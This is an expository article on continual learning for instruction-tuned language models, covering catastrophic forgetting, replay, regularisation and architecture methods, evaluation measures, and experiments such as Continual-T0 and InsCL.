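# Replay, architecture and regularisation methods for continual learning on instruction data

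## Instruction data that arrives task by task, and why models forget

Continual learning means training one model on data that changes over time, with the aim of adding new abilities while keeping existing ones. Neural networks learn new tasks well, but ordinary training on a new task tends to damage performance on earlier ones, often quickly and severely. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Most methods for reducing it retrain on old examples (replay), give tasks their own parameters (architecture methods) or penalise harmful changes to the model (regularisation). The problem matters for large language models because developers keep adapting them after release, and much of the data they use is written instructions paired with good responses.

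### Instruction tuning

Pre-training teaches a language model to continue text. Instruction tuning then fine-tunes the model, which means that it continues the training on a smaller and more specific dataset, here one whose examples pair a natural-language instruction, and often an input, with the desired response. If $x$ is the instruction together with the input, $y$ the response and $\theta$ the model's weights, training minimises

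$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

so that each token of the response (a word or a piece of one) becomes more probable given everything before it.

Several continual-learning experiments draw their tasks from one public collection. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, gathered 1,616 tasks of 76 types from 88 contributors, about five million input-output pairs in all. Every task has a definition, some positive examples with correct outputs, and some negative examples with wrong outputs, each with a short explanation. One of the tasks asks the model to detect small talk in negotiations over camping supplies:

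| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Definition | Given an utterance and up to three utterances before it, output "Yes" if the speaker is using small talk, meaning talk about something other than the negotiation that builds rapport. Otherwise output "No". |
| Positive example | Input: "Me too. I hope you have a wonderful camping trip." Output: "Yes". Explanation: wishing the other party a good trip is small talk. |
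| Negative example | Input: "My item is food too", in answer to a question about the most needed item. Output: "Yes". Explanation: this output is wrong, because the utterance only moves the negotiation forward. |
| Input to answer | "That's awesome! I really love being out here with my son", followed by a request for food. |
| Expected output | "Yes" |

Wang and colleagues build the model's prompt by putting the text of the instruction's parts before the input to be answered. By default they use the definition and two positive examples, which worked about as well as any longer combination. They score answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how far the model's text overlaps with a reference text, here on a scale from 0 to 100. ROUGE-L is crude for some tasks, such as grammar correction, where copying the input scores well, but it can score both classification and free writing.

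### Why train in sequence at all

In a task stream, the tasks $t_1, \dots, t_T$ arrive one after another. In *CITB* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for continual instruction tuning, each task has its own instruction and training, validation and test sets, and a single model must learn the tasks in order. While the model trains on task $j$, it cannot access the training data of tasks $1$ to $j-1$, except perhaps for a small stored subset.

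An alternative to training on each task as it arrives is to wait, pool all the data and train again. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) note in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that companies tend to retrain their networks from scratch periodically, despite the large amount of computation required. For large language models, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning of Large Language Models*, call repeating the pre-training with added data prohibitively expensive.

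For instruction data alone, expense is a weaker reason to avoid retraining than it seems. Wang and colleagues found that performance on unseen tasks stopped improving at about 64 training examples per task. With their 757 English training tasks, that is fewer than 50,000 examples, a small dataset to store or train on again. Reaching a high score on one particular task may well take more examples. A developer who owns all the data and expects few updates should probably redo the instruction-tuning stage.

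The stronger reasons for training task by task are limited access to data and the timing of new tasks. A hospital that adapts a general model to medicine never had the original developer's data, and privacy rules may forbid keeping last year's customer conversations. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of industrial practice, lists privacy, compute, cost and latency among the constraints on updating deployed models. It also describes models that must repeatedly absorb new information and new forms of task. Developers cannot pool data for tasks that do not exist yet, such as those that arise as a dialogue system acquires new domains and new kinds of request.

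### How new training damages old abilities

Fine-tuning uses gradient descent. Each step computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly the opposite way. An ordinary network does not reserve particular weights for particular tasks, so a step computed only on new data also changes weights that the old tasks depend on.

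Let $L_{\text{old}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ be the losses on old and new data, and $\eta$ the size of the step. To a first approximation, one step on the new data changes the old loss by

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta)^{\top} \nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta).$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their inner product is positive and training on the new task also lowers the old loss. If they conflict, the inner product is negative and the old loss rises. Sequential fine-tuning, which trains on each task in turn with no protection against forgetting, never computes $\nabla L_{\text{old}}$, so it cannot detect a conflict.

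A model with two weights can show why forgetting happens. Suppose task 1 has the loss $(w_1 - 1)^2$ and task 2 the loss $(w_1 + w_2 - 3)^2$. Training on task 1 from zero gives $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 0$. Training on task 2 then increases both weights equally, because task 2's loss depends only on their sum, and stops at $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = 1$. The loss on task 2 is now 0, but the loss on task 1 has risen from 0 to 1. The weights $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 2$ would have solved both tasks, but task 2's loss is the same for either solution, so training on it alone did not favour the one that also suited task 1. Van de Ven and colleagues make the same point about real networks. The same network learns both tasks when training interleaves them, so a lack of capacity is not the cause of forgetting.

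Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) derive the formula above in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* and test it on language models. They trained each model only on the benchmark questions it had answered incorrectly. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned 168 new answers and lost 188 old ones. They then took the questions the model had already answered correctly whose gradients conflicted with the new data, and ranked them by the strength of the conflict. The model forgot 137 questions (48.9%) in the third with the strongest conflict and 4 (1.4%) in the third with the weakest. Most of their other combinations of five models and four question sets look similar, though the gap nearly vanishes for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on medical questions (32 against 28). The formula strictly covers only a single small step, so it is informative that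 the pattern persists over the many steps of real training.

The problem of forgetting is older than deep learning. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) then showed that the small connectionist networks of the time forgot drastically. McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting "catastrophic" because people forget much less.

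A lower score does not show which part of the model is damaged. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences of classification tasks, then retrained only the output head, the last layer, which turns the model's internal representation into probabilities for tokens or labels. This closed about three quarters of the gap between plain sequential fine-tuning and joint training, in which the model sees all tasks' data together. For models trained with replay or distillation (training a model to match an earlier model's outputs), it closed 96–99%. Much of the ability that seemed lost was still in the model's internal representation, which the old head no longer decoded correctly.

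The experiments in *A Deafening Silence* (2026) also point to the output layer, particularly the rows for tokens that are rare in the new data. Changing one optimiser setting for that layer during training removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven experimental settings, but editing the drifted rows afterwards recovered under 5%. This is somewhat at odds with the recovery that Kim and colleagues report from retraining the head. Retraining a head uses fresh examples and editing rows need not, which may explain part of the difference. Kim and colleagues also worked with classification, where heads are known to be biased towards recently learned labels. It is less clear how much a new head would recover for a model that writes long answers.

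### Stability and plasticity

Freezing all the weights would prevent forgetting, but it would also prevent learning. Methods that improve stability, the retention of old abilities, often reduce plasticity, the capacity to acquire new ones, and vice versa. Van de Ven and colleagues illustrate why an average score cannot show this balance with two models that both average 50%: one scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, while the other is completely rigid and scores 100% and then 0%. *From Weights to Features* (2026) uses the term intransigence for the second failure, in which strong constraints leave the model unable to learn new tasks. Plasticity can also decline without such constraints. Jiang and colleagues describe how repeated updates accumulate interference until a model learns new material less readily.

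Experiments usually compare a method with sequential fine-tuning as a lower reference point and joint training, which uses data from all tasks at once, as an upper one. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this on a stream of eight tasks, with models of seven to eight billion parameters. Neither reference point is a strict bound. When Zhang and colleagues tested models on tasks from the instruction tuning that preceded the stream, a replay run scored 47.1 and the joint run 44.7. They attribute this to the replay run having trained on its stored examples many times.

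### LoRA

Many of the methods for large models do not change the original weights at all. They add an adapter, a small trainable module, to a frozen model. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. A layer that multiplied its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_0$ now computes

$$h = W_0 x + BAx.$$

$W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns and stays frozen. Training changes only $B$, which is $d \times r$, and $A$, which is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. $B$ starts at zero, so at first the layer behaves exactly as before. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 8$, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues report that for GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the file saved for each task shrinks from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

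LoRA alone does not prevent forgetting. Removing $BA$ restores the original model exactly, so anything that model could do is recoverable. But if a single pair $A, B$ is trained on all the tasks in sequence, later tasks overwrite what those weights learned from earlier ones. Yang and colleagues found similar forgetting with LoRA and with full fine-tuning.

### Three measures and a worked example

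Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed testing the model on every task after each stage of training. Write $a_{j,i}$ for the score on task $i$ after training on task $j$. Zhang and colleagues define three summaries for instruction streams:

$$\text{final average} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{T,i}$$

$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,i} - a_{i,i}\right)$$

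$$\text{forward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} a_{i-1,i}$$

Take a stream of three tasks with these scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 60 | 20 | not needed |
| After training on task 2 | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| After training on task 3 | 45 | 65 | 80 |

The final average is the mean of the bottom row, $(45 + 65 + 80)/3 = 63.3$. Backward transfer is the mean change in a task's score from the end of its own training to the bottom row, leaving out the last task because no training followed it. Task 1 lost 15 points and task 2 lost 5, so backward transfer is $(-15 - 5)/2 = -10$. Forward transfer is the mean score just before training on a task, $(20 + 30)/2 = 25$.

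Backward transfer is normally negative. In the comparisons in *Turning Back Without Forgetting* (2026), which include a stream of Super-NaturalInstructions tasks, it was negative for every competing method and positive only for the proposed one. A value near zero can also mean that the model learned little in the first place. If the model had reached only 46 on task 1 and ended at 45, it would show almost no forgetting.

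Forward transfer needs even more care, because the name covers at least three formulas. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato subtract the score of a randomly initialised model. If that score were 5 on both tasks, the example would give 20. Kim and colleagues use the gain from training on the task itself, $a_{i,i} - a_{i-1,i}$, which gives $(50 + 50)/2 = 50$ for the same run. As they point out, this measures plasticity. Figures from different papers are hard to compare until the reader has checked which formula each paper used.

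### What instruction data changes

Older work on continual learning mostly used classification, where each new task could bring new labels and so new units in the output layer. Such a model has no meaningful way to answer a task before training on it. With instruction data, every task takes text in and gives text out, and all tasks share one output space, the model's vocabulary. The model can therefore attempt task 3 before any training on it, and the 30 in the example is an ordinary score. But no task has its own output layer to protect it from changes made while training on other tasks. The "Yes" of the small-talk task is the same token, with the same output weights, as the "Yes" of every other task in the stream.

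The instruction also describes the task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had pointed out that a task's label could be a paragraph of natural language rather than a number, and that such a description could distinguish two tasks that require different outputs for the same input. There is some evidence that describing the task also limits forgetting. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned T5-small sequentially on 38 tasks. When the instruction was only a short identifier (such as "task565_circa_answer_generation"), backward transfer was −30.3 and the final average was 13.9. With a definition and two positive examples, the same procedure gave −2.8 and 34.8. Adding two negative examples per task raised the average to 40.4 but worsened backward transfer to −7.1, so longer instructions do not always reduce forgetting. T5-small is tiny by current standards, and the size of the effect may not carry over to larger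 models.

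## How methods are sorted into three families, and what the sorting leaves out

A method has to carry something over from earlier tasks to limit forgetting. *A continual learning survey* (De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues, 2019) sorted methods by "how task specific information is stored and used" as the tasks arrive. Replay methods store this information in examples, regularisation methods in a penalty that holds the model near its earlier state, and what the survey called parameter isolation methods in parameters set aside for each task. Most later surveys call the last family architecture-based.

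Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning for Generative AI*, write the three families as edits to one training objective. Plain training on task $j$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_j}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right],$$

where $D_j$ is the task's data, $f_\theta$ the model and $\ell$ the loss. The edits are:

| Family | What training minimises | Where old information sits |
|---|---|---|
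| Replay | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_j \cup M}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right]$ | In the buffer $M$ of old examples |
| Regularisation | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_j}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right] + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta, \theta_{\text{old}})$ | In the penalty $\Omega$, which compares the model with its earlier weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$ |
| Architecture | The plain objective, over new parameters $\theta_{\text{new}}$ only | In the frozen parameters $\theta_{\text{old}}$ |

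The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A method could also change the loss $\ell$, the input $x$, or the procedure that minimises the objective. Most disputes about the sorting concern methods that change one of these.

### Names, and the route into instruction tuning

De Lange and colleagues wrote about image classification with clear boundaries between tasks and a separate output layer for each task. They noted that their grouping overlaps with earlier ones.

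"Parameter isolation" names a purpose, which is to stop tasks from overwriting each other. The family includes networks that grow a branch (or a whole copy) for each task, and also networks of fixed size in which each task gets its own part. "Dynamic architecture", another common name, fits only the growing kind. "Architecture-based" is the broadest name and the vaguest. Zheng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Lifelong Learning of Large Language Models*, list six kinds under it:

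- prompt tuning, which trains extra vectors placed before the input;
- prefix tuning, which does the same at every layer;
- LoRA;
- other adapters;
- mixtures of experts, in which a gate picks among sub-networks;
- expansion of the model itself.

Taken literally, this covers too much. A single LoRA module trained on every task in turn changes the architecture and isolates nothing.

The three families were applied first to images and then, over a few years, to language. Biesialska and colleagues published an early language survey in 2020, which Zheng and colleagues describe as covering word and sentence representations, language modelling, question answering, text classification and translation. Ke and Liu (2022), in *Continual Learning of Natural Language Processing Tasks*, said they knew of no other language survey at the time, and criticised this one for covering forgetting but not transfer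 between tasks. They kept the three families, which they trace to computer vision, but explain why regularisation is harder to use with language models. Penalising changes to important weights requires estimating which weights are important, and that takes the pre-training data, which people who download a model do not have. Many systems therefore freeze the language model and train only added modules, which puts them in the architecture family.

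In 2023, the CITB benchmark of Zhang and colleagues applied established methods, including replay, to streams of instructions. According to *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the results suggested that existing methods did not make full use of the instructions. This is not very surprising, since researchers had designed the families for labelled images and none of the three definitions mentions a description of the task.

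### Rival schemes

Ke and Liu had already added a fourth family for language, which they call instruction-based, but it may not need to be separate. One such method, by Yin and colleagues, replays the instructions of past tasks instead of their raw data, and Chen and colleagues classify it as replay. That seems right by De Lange and colleagues' criterion, since the instruction text is the stored information.

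Other authors have drawn the lines elsewhere:

| Survey | Groups besides replay, regularisation and architecture |
|---|---|
| Ke and Liu | Instruction-based |
| Shi and colleagues | Optimisation-based and representation-based |
| Zheng and colleagues | Distillation-based |
| Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Advances of Multimodal Continual Learning* | Prompt-based |

Optimisation-based methods change how training computes each weight update, and representation-based methods rely on internal features that stay useful across tasks. Shi and colleagues name both groups but describe only the usual three families, because those are the ones researchers have applied extensively to large language models.

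Methods that edit the gradient fit naturally in the optimisation group, but Ke and Liu count them as regularisation, and in 2022 they knew of such methods only in computer vision. A separate gradient-based group would cover nearly the same methods as the optimisation group. The choice depends on whether one sorts methods by what they keep or by the training step they edit. The classification of prompt-based methods also varies. Yu and colleagues, who survey models that combine text with images or other data, list them separately, while Zheng and colleagues treat trained prompts as one more kind of added parameter.

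Chen and colleagues, whose survey dates from March 2026, keep the three families but first divide the field by stage of training:

- **Continual pre-training** means further training on raw text. Here their groups are replay, data augmentation (for example, rewriting documents as reading-comprehension exercises), process optimisation (for example, doing instruction tuning before the new documents instead of after) and architecture. Regularisation has no group of its own.
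- **Continual fine-tuning**, which includes instruction tuning, has the usual three.
- **Continual alignment** means updating a model as human preferences about its responses change. The division here is between methods that use reinforcement learning and methods that do not.

This arrangement is less tidy than a single list, but it fits the evidence better because the same family can matter a great deal at one stage and hardly at all at another. It also groups alignment methods by training objective, which the three families leave out.

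### Methods that fit in two places

A-GEM, a faster relative of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, stores old examples and uses their gradient to remove the part of a new update that would raise the loss on them, but it does not train on them. De Lange and colleagues class it as replay because it has a buffer. Ke and Liu do too, but note that the saved data only regularise the training. A-GEM would fit the optimisation group equally well.

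Distillation penalises a model for departing from an earlier model's outputs, and computing the penalty requires data. De Lange and colleagues treat it as regularisation, as do Guo and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues make it a separate group and subdivide it by whether the data are new examples, stored old ones, or synthetic imitations of old ones. The method is hard to classify because its data can also carry old information. With new examples, that information comes only from the earlier model, but with stored ones it also comes from a buffer, which makes the method both replay and regularisation.

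O-LoRA trains a new LoRA module for each task and adds a penalty that pushes the modules towards non-overlapping directions. Chen and colleagues classify it only as an architecture method, although the penalty, which is meant to limit interference, is an ordinary regulariser.

Two other methods fall into different families depending on the survey. For each task, HAT learns a mask that controls which units later training may change. De Lange and colleagues count such masks as isolation, while Chen and colleagues count HAT as regularisation. LFPT5 trains a prompt, generates imitation examples of earlier tasks and distils on them. Zheng and colleagues list it under both replay and distillation, Ke and Liu under both replay and regularisation, and Chen and colleagues, in a comparison of methods, under architecture. None of these labels is wrong. Guo and colleagues file each method by its main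 functional component and describe the rest in the text, which is workable but requires a judgement about which component is the main one.

### Changing the training objective

All three families keep the loss $\ell$, whereas reinforcement learning replaces it. The model generates several responses of its own, rather than learning from given ones as in supervised fine-tuning. A reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Several groups have reported that models forget much less this way. If that holds generally, changing the objective protects old abilities without any buffer or reserved parameters.

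Researchers who report the effect disagree about its cause, according to *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Shenfeld and colleagues attribute it partly to the penalty that common algorithms such as GRPO place on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of an earlier version. Other groups found that this penalty matters little, and some instead attribute the effect to the model training on text it generated itself.

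Luo and colleagues doubt the effect, or at least its strength. One of the supporting studies tested a model on datasets released two to seven years before it, which the model may have met in pre-training. Another relied on a single jigsaw task. They therefore built a stream of five tasks from datasets released between May and October 2025: medical images, finding a path on a grid, mathematics with figures, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. They trained vision-language models of three sizes (2, 4 and 8 billion parameters) on the tasks in that order, updating all the weights. For the middle size the results were:

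| Method | Mean accuracy just after each task | Mean accuracy at the end | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | −28.1 |
| GRPO, without its KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 | −13.6 |
| GSPO, a later algorithm without the penalty | 70.1 | 55.9 | −17.7 |

The experiment shows that reinforcement learning does not prevent forgetting, but it appears to support the weaker claim that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. On the same figures, it caused about half to two thirds as much forgetting, and the ratios are similar at the other two sizes.

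Even the weaker claim needs some caution, because the two kinds of training differed in more than the objective. The supervised models learned to give bare answers, while the reinforcement-learning models had a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. This change of prompt alone raised the untrained model's score on the path-finding task from 3.3 to 20.8. Path-finding also accounts for nearly 60% of the total loss in every row of the table, and its scoring probably exaggerates the averages, because one wrong step makes a whole route count as a failure. The damage was still real, since under GRPO the score on this task fell from 46.1 to 15.3, below the 20.8 the model scored before any training.

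Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the KL penalty applies to the wrong data. It limits how far the model's behaviour drifts on the current task's prompts, but forgetting is drift on the prompts of earlier tasks, and limiting the first kind of drift limits the second only if the tasks are similar. When they added the penalty to GRPO, the model learned the new tasks less well at both sizes they tested. Final accuracy rose from 48.5 to 52.2 for the 4-billion-parameter model and fell from 44.3 to 42.3 for the 2-billion one.

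Their remedy, CPO, starts from GSPO, records which weights moved most during each task (the top 2.5% in each weight tensor for the 4-billion-parameter model), and penalises later movement of those weights. Final accuracy rose to 67.3 and backward transfer to −3.0. Protecting an equally large random set of weights gave a final accuracy of 56.2, about the same as GSPO alone, so the choice of weights matters. CPO is a regularisation method applied to a reinforcement-learning objective, so a developer can choose the objective and the method family separately. These tasks all involve images, and it is not yet known how closely text-only instruction streams follow the same pattern.

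### Memory outside the weights

The three families also leave out methods that keep new knowledge outside the model's parameters. Zheng and colleagues first separate internal knowledge, which enters the parameters through training, from external knowledge, which stays in documents or tools. To use external knowledge, the system searches a collection and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, or the model calls a program. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) sorts methods in a related way, by whether they update the context, the parameters, or a separate memory or state.

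*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* shows that a model can forget even when its weights are fixed. Its experiments apply eight methods to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model over a sequence of three unrelated tasks (using tools, answering financial questions, biology), with 500 training examples per task. Two of the methods change only text and leave the weights alone. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request, and keeps the versions that score best. ACE maintains a written playbook by adding, keeping and dropping entries. GEPA raised performance on the financial questions by almost 40% during that stage, then lost nearly all of the gain during the biology stage. ACE was slightly more stable but followed the same pattern.

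Each stage starts from the previous stage's prompt and optimises it on the new data alone, so the prompt loses what it gained from earlier data, as weights do in sequential fine-tuning. The original model is unchanged. Saving a copy of the prompt after each stage would prevent the loss, provided that something could pick the right copy for each request. Such a system would amount to an architecture method whose modules are pieces of text.

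Some surveys already apply this distinction loosely. Chen and colleagues classify both MAC and CLOB as architecture methods. MAC compresses new data into a memory that a frozen model uses. CLOB keeps written summaries of what it has learned, for use with a model whose weights the user cannot access.

Storing what a model learns as text is not always worse than storing it in the weights. On the three unrelated tasks, only SDFT, a fine-tuning method with distillation, finished with every score at or above the untrained model's. But in a different setting, where the model acts inside an application and its earlier actions change the state it works in, ACE's playbook and ordinary fine-tuning both beat the unadapted model at every sequence length tried. These results come from one model and a handful of task sequences, so they may not generalise.

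The same work raises a more basic difficulty, that some old information should be forgotten. The study trained models on facts that had changed between four Wikipedia snapshots, from November 2025 to February 2026, and also tested unchanged facts to check whether the training had damaged other knowledge. Distillation-based methods, which keep a model close to its earlier version, were slow to replace outdated facts. GRPO adapted best, though it was sensitive to noisy rewards. None of the three families distinguishes knowledge worth keeping from outdated knowledge, and neither does backward transfer unless someone updates the old test answers.

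### What a family label is good for

The families differ in where they keep old information, which affects who can use them. An organisation that must delete its customers' conversations cannot keep a buffer of them. A user who reaches a model only through a paid service cannot freeze its weights or penalise changes to them. The 2019 sorting still works well for questions like these, and the extra groups in later schemes add little.

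Sorting methods into families does not rank them. A buffer of ten examples per task and a complete archive of past data are both replay, yet they can differ more from each other than either does from a method in another family. A family's popularity does not show that its methods are better either. Chen and colleagues tabulate 18 representative methods for continual fine-tuning, of which thirteen are marked as using architecture, seven replay and only one regularisation. Regularisation is rare partly because tracking the importance of billions of weights takes a lot of computing resources.

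Three of the 18 methods are marked under two families, but this understates the mixing, because O-LoRA is marked under only one even though it also uses a penalty. Ke and Liu noted in 2022 that one system may combine several families. Guo and colleagues' formulas show why. A replay buffer changes the training data, a penalty adds a term to the loss, and an adapter restricts which parameters are updated, so a single training run can include all three.

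## Replay: training again on old instruction data

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, so training again includes the loss on old data, which sequential fine-tuning leaves out. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) traces the idea to Robins, who proposed it in 1995 as "rehearsal". According to Jiang and colleagues, replay is one of the most common methods in practical systems that update models incrementally.

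On a stream of instruction tasks, each stage goes as follows:

1. Draw a fraction $r$ of the training examples of every earlier task.
2. Add them to the current task's examples and shuffle.
3. Fine-tune the model on the mixture with the ordinary instruction-tuning loss.
4. Store a sample of the current task for later stages.

Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022), in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, write the training set for task $i$ as

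$$D_i^r = D_i \cup \bigcup_{j=1}^{i-1} r D_j,$$

where $D_i$ is the current task's data and $rD_j$ is a sample containing a fraction $r$ of task $j$'s data. With $r = 0$ this is sequential fine-tuning, and with $r = 1$ it is joint training on everything so far.

In a simple case, replaying a single old example can be enough to prevent forgetting. In the two-weight model from earlier, task 1 has the loss $(w_1 - 1)^2$ and task 2 has the loss $(w_1 + w_2 - 3)^2$. Training on task 2 alone made the model worse at task 1. If the training data also include the task 1 example, gradient descent reaches $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 2$, which solves both tasks.

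Replay suits instruction data because each stored example includes its own instruction. The model needs no task label at test time, and the developer does not have to work out which weights matter for which task. Step 4 requires knowing when each task ends, but reservoir sampling removes this requirement by keeping a random sample of all the data seen so far.

### Continual-T0

Scialom and colleagues ran the first test of replay on instruction-tuned models. They started from the 3- and 11-billion-parameter versions of T0, a T5 language model trained jointly on 50 datasets. They trained them on eight new tasks, nearly all of which involve free-form writing: simplifying text, writing headlines that contain a given word, writing haiku, answering COVID-19 questions without a reference text, asking curious questions, replying with empathy, explaining logical relations between sentences, and writing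 tweets in the style of a given author.

They first trained the smaller model on one new task at a time, with $r$ set to 0, 0.25% or 1%. It learned the new task equally well at all three values. Its scores on 12 other datasets, which T0 had never trained on, collapsed without replay, stayed almost stable at 0.25% and did not change at 1%. The buffer contained nothing from those 12 datasets, so replaying T0's training tasks also protected abilities that T0 had only picked up indirectly.

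With all eight tasks in sequence and $r$ at 1%, the 3-billion-parameter model kept 98.0% of its upper bound on average and the 11-billion one 99.8%. Some of the scores for the smaller model were:

| | Before the stream | Upper bound | After the stream, with replay | After the stream, with LAMOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0's 50 training datasets | 49.8 | 49.8 | 47.9 | 32.6 |
| 12 datasets never trained on | 48.2 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 33.6 |
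| Haiku (third task) | 34.2 | 62.6 | 60.4 | 25.8 |
| COVID-19 questions (fourth task) | 47.6 | 90.0 | 86.8 | 46.6 |
| Tweets in an author's style (eighth task) | 54.4 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 50.1 |

Reversing the order of the eight tasks gave similar results. LAMOL, which generates its old examples, performed poorly, as discussed below.

Scialom and colleagues define the upper bound for a task as the best score the model reaches when fine-tuned only on that task. But for all eight new tasks, at both model sizes, the published bounds are identical to the scores the sequential run reached just after training on each task. The percentages therefore measure forgetting. They would not show whether the model learned a task less well because replay took up part of its training, although the experiment with single tasks suggests that this effect was small.

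Scialom and colleagues also asked why so little replay was enough, and repeated the experiment from three other starting points. T5 with 3 billion parameters and no instruction tuning did about as well as T0, so instruction tuning was not the reason. The far smaller T5-small learned less but also kept most of what it learned (51.8 on haiku against a bound of 53.4). A 3-billion-parameter model with random weights failed, and they conclude that the ability to learn continually comes from pre-training and not from scale. The evidence about scale seems sound for tasks like these, but the evidence about pre-training is weaker because the random model never learned the tasks and so had nothing to forget. Its best and final scores on haiku were both 9.6.

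### What "1 per cent" means

Continual-T0 was trained on 1% of each earlier dataset alongside each new task, and by the eighth new task these old examples made up 36% of the training data. Scialom and colleagues set every dataset to 100,000 training examples, repeating examples from the small ones, so 1% meant 1,000 examples per dataset. By the eighth task there were 57 earlier datasets (T0's original 50 and seven new ones), so the mixture held about 57,000 old examples and 100,000 new ones.

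In general, if $m$ earlier tasks have the same size as the current one, the replayed share of the mixture is

$$\frac{rm}{1 + rm}.$$

Even the 0.25% setting gave a share of about 11%, because the model had already trained on 50 datasets when the stream began. For small datasets, the 1% figure understates how much of the data the buffer covered. The COVID-19 dataset has 2,019 question-answer pairs, so 1,000 stored examples could include up to half of it.

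Replay can still work with far fewer old examples. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with LoRA on five Super-NaturalInstructions tasks of 2,000 examples each. Storing 1% means keeping 20 examples per task, so replay makes up less than 4% of the data even at the fifth task. The final average score over three task orders was 19.0 without replay, 49.7 with 1% stored, and 53.1 with joint training. Storing 10% raised the score only to 50.3, and in one of the three orders 1% did better.

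So the percentage is a poor way to compare experiments. The number of examples per task and the replayed share of each batch are more informative. Between these two studies, the number of examples per task differs by a factor of 50 and the replayed share by a factor of about nine.

### Choosing which examples to replay

Random sampling is the default and is hard to beat. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *InsCL*, tried to improve on it by using the instructions. They merged 765 English tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions into 16 larger ones and trained all the weights of LLaMA-7B on them in sequence, with a budget of 200 replayed examples per earlier task.

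InsCL first decides how to divide the budget. It turns each instruction into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and computes the Wasserstein distance $W_{j,i}$ between the instructions of an old task $j$ and those of the current task $i$. This is the lowest average cost of moving one set of vectors onto the other. If $M$ is the total budget, task $j$ receives

$$n_j = M \, \frac{W_{j,i}}{\sum_{k<i} W_{k,i}}$$

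examples, so old tasks that differ most from the current one get the most replay. The reasoning is that training on a similar task already helps to preserve the old one.

InsCL then favours informative instructions within each task. GPT-4 labels every instruction with tags for its intentions, and the score of an instruction with $T$ tags is

$$\text{InsInfo} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{N}{f_t},$$

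where $N$ is the number of stored instructions and $f_t$ is how many of them have tag $t$. An instruction with many rare tags scores high. Suppose there are 100 stored instructions. One with two tags, which appear on 10 and 50 instructions, scores $\log 10 + \log 2 \approx 3.0$, while one with only the commoner tag scores 0.69. InsCL samples in proportion to the score, so the first instruction gets over four times as many replayed examples.

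The comparison below gives average scores on earlier tasks, as a percentage of the score a model gets when trained on each task alone. Prototype examples are those nearest the centres of clusters in the old data, and prototype instructions are those nearest the centres of clusters of instructions.

| Replay rule | Hard tasks first | Random order | Easy tasks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 81.1 | 87.6 |
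| Random examples | 88.0 | 92.9 | 95.2 |
| Prototype examples | 78.1 | 83.5 | 90.1 |
| Prototype instructions | 88.3 | 93.0 | 93.9 |
| Instructions least like the current task's | 80.9 | 86.5 | 91.1 |
| InsCL | 90.5 | 94.4 | 96.2 |

Most of the benefit comes from replaying any old data. Random replay scores 8 to 14 points higher than no replay, and InsCL adds another 1.0 to 2.5. Two of the plausible-sounding selection rules do much worse than random choice. Choosing prototype examples does badly because many of them combine a long instruction with a short input. Their embeddings are then nearly identical, so the rule keeps picking near-duplicates. InsCL depends on well-written instructions, since vague ones distort the distances and tags it uses.

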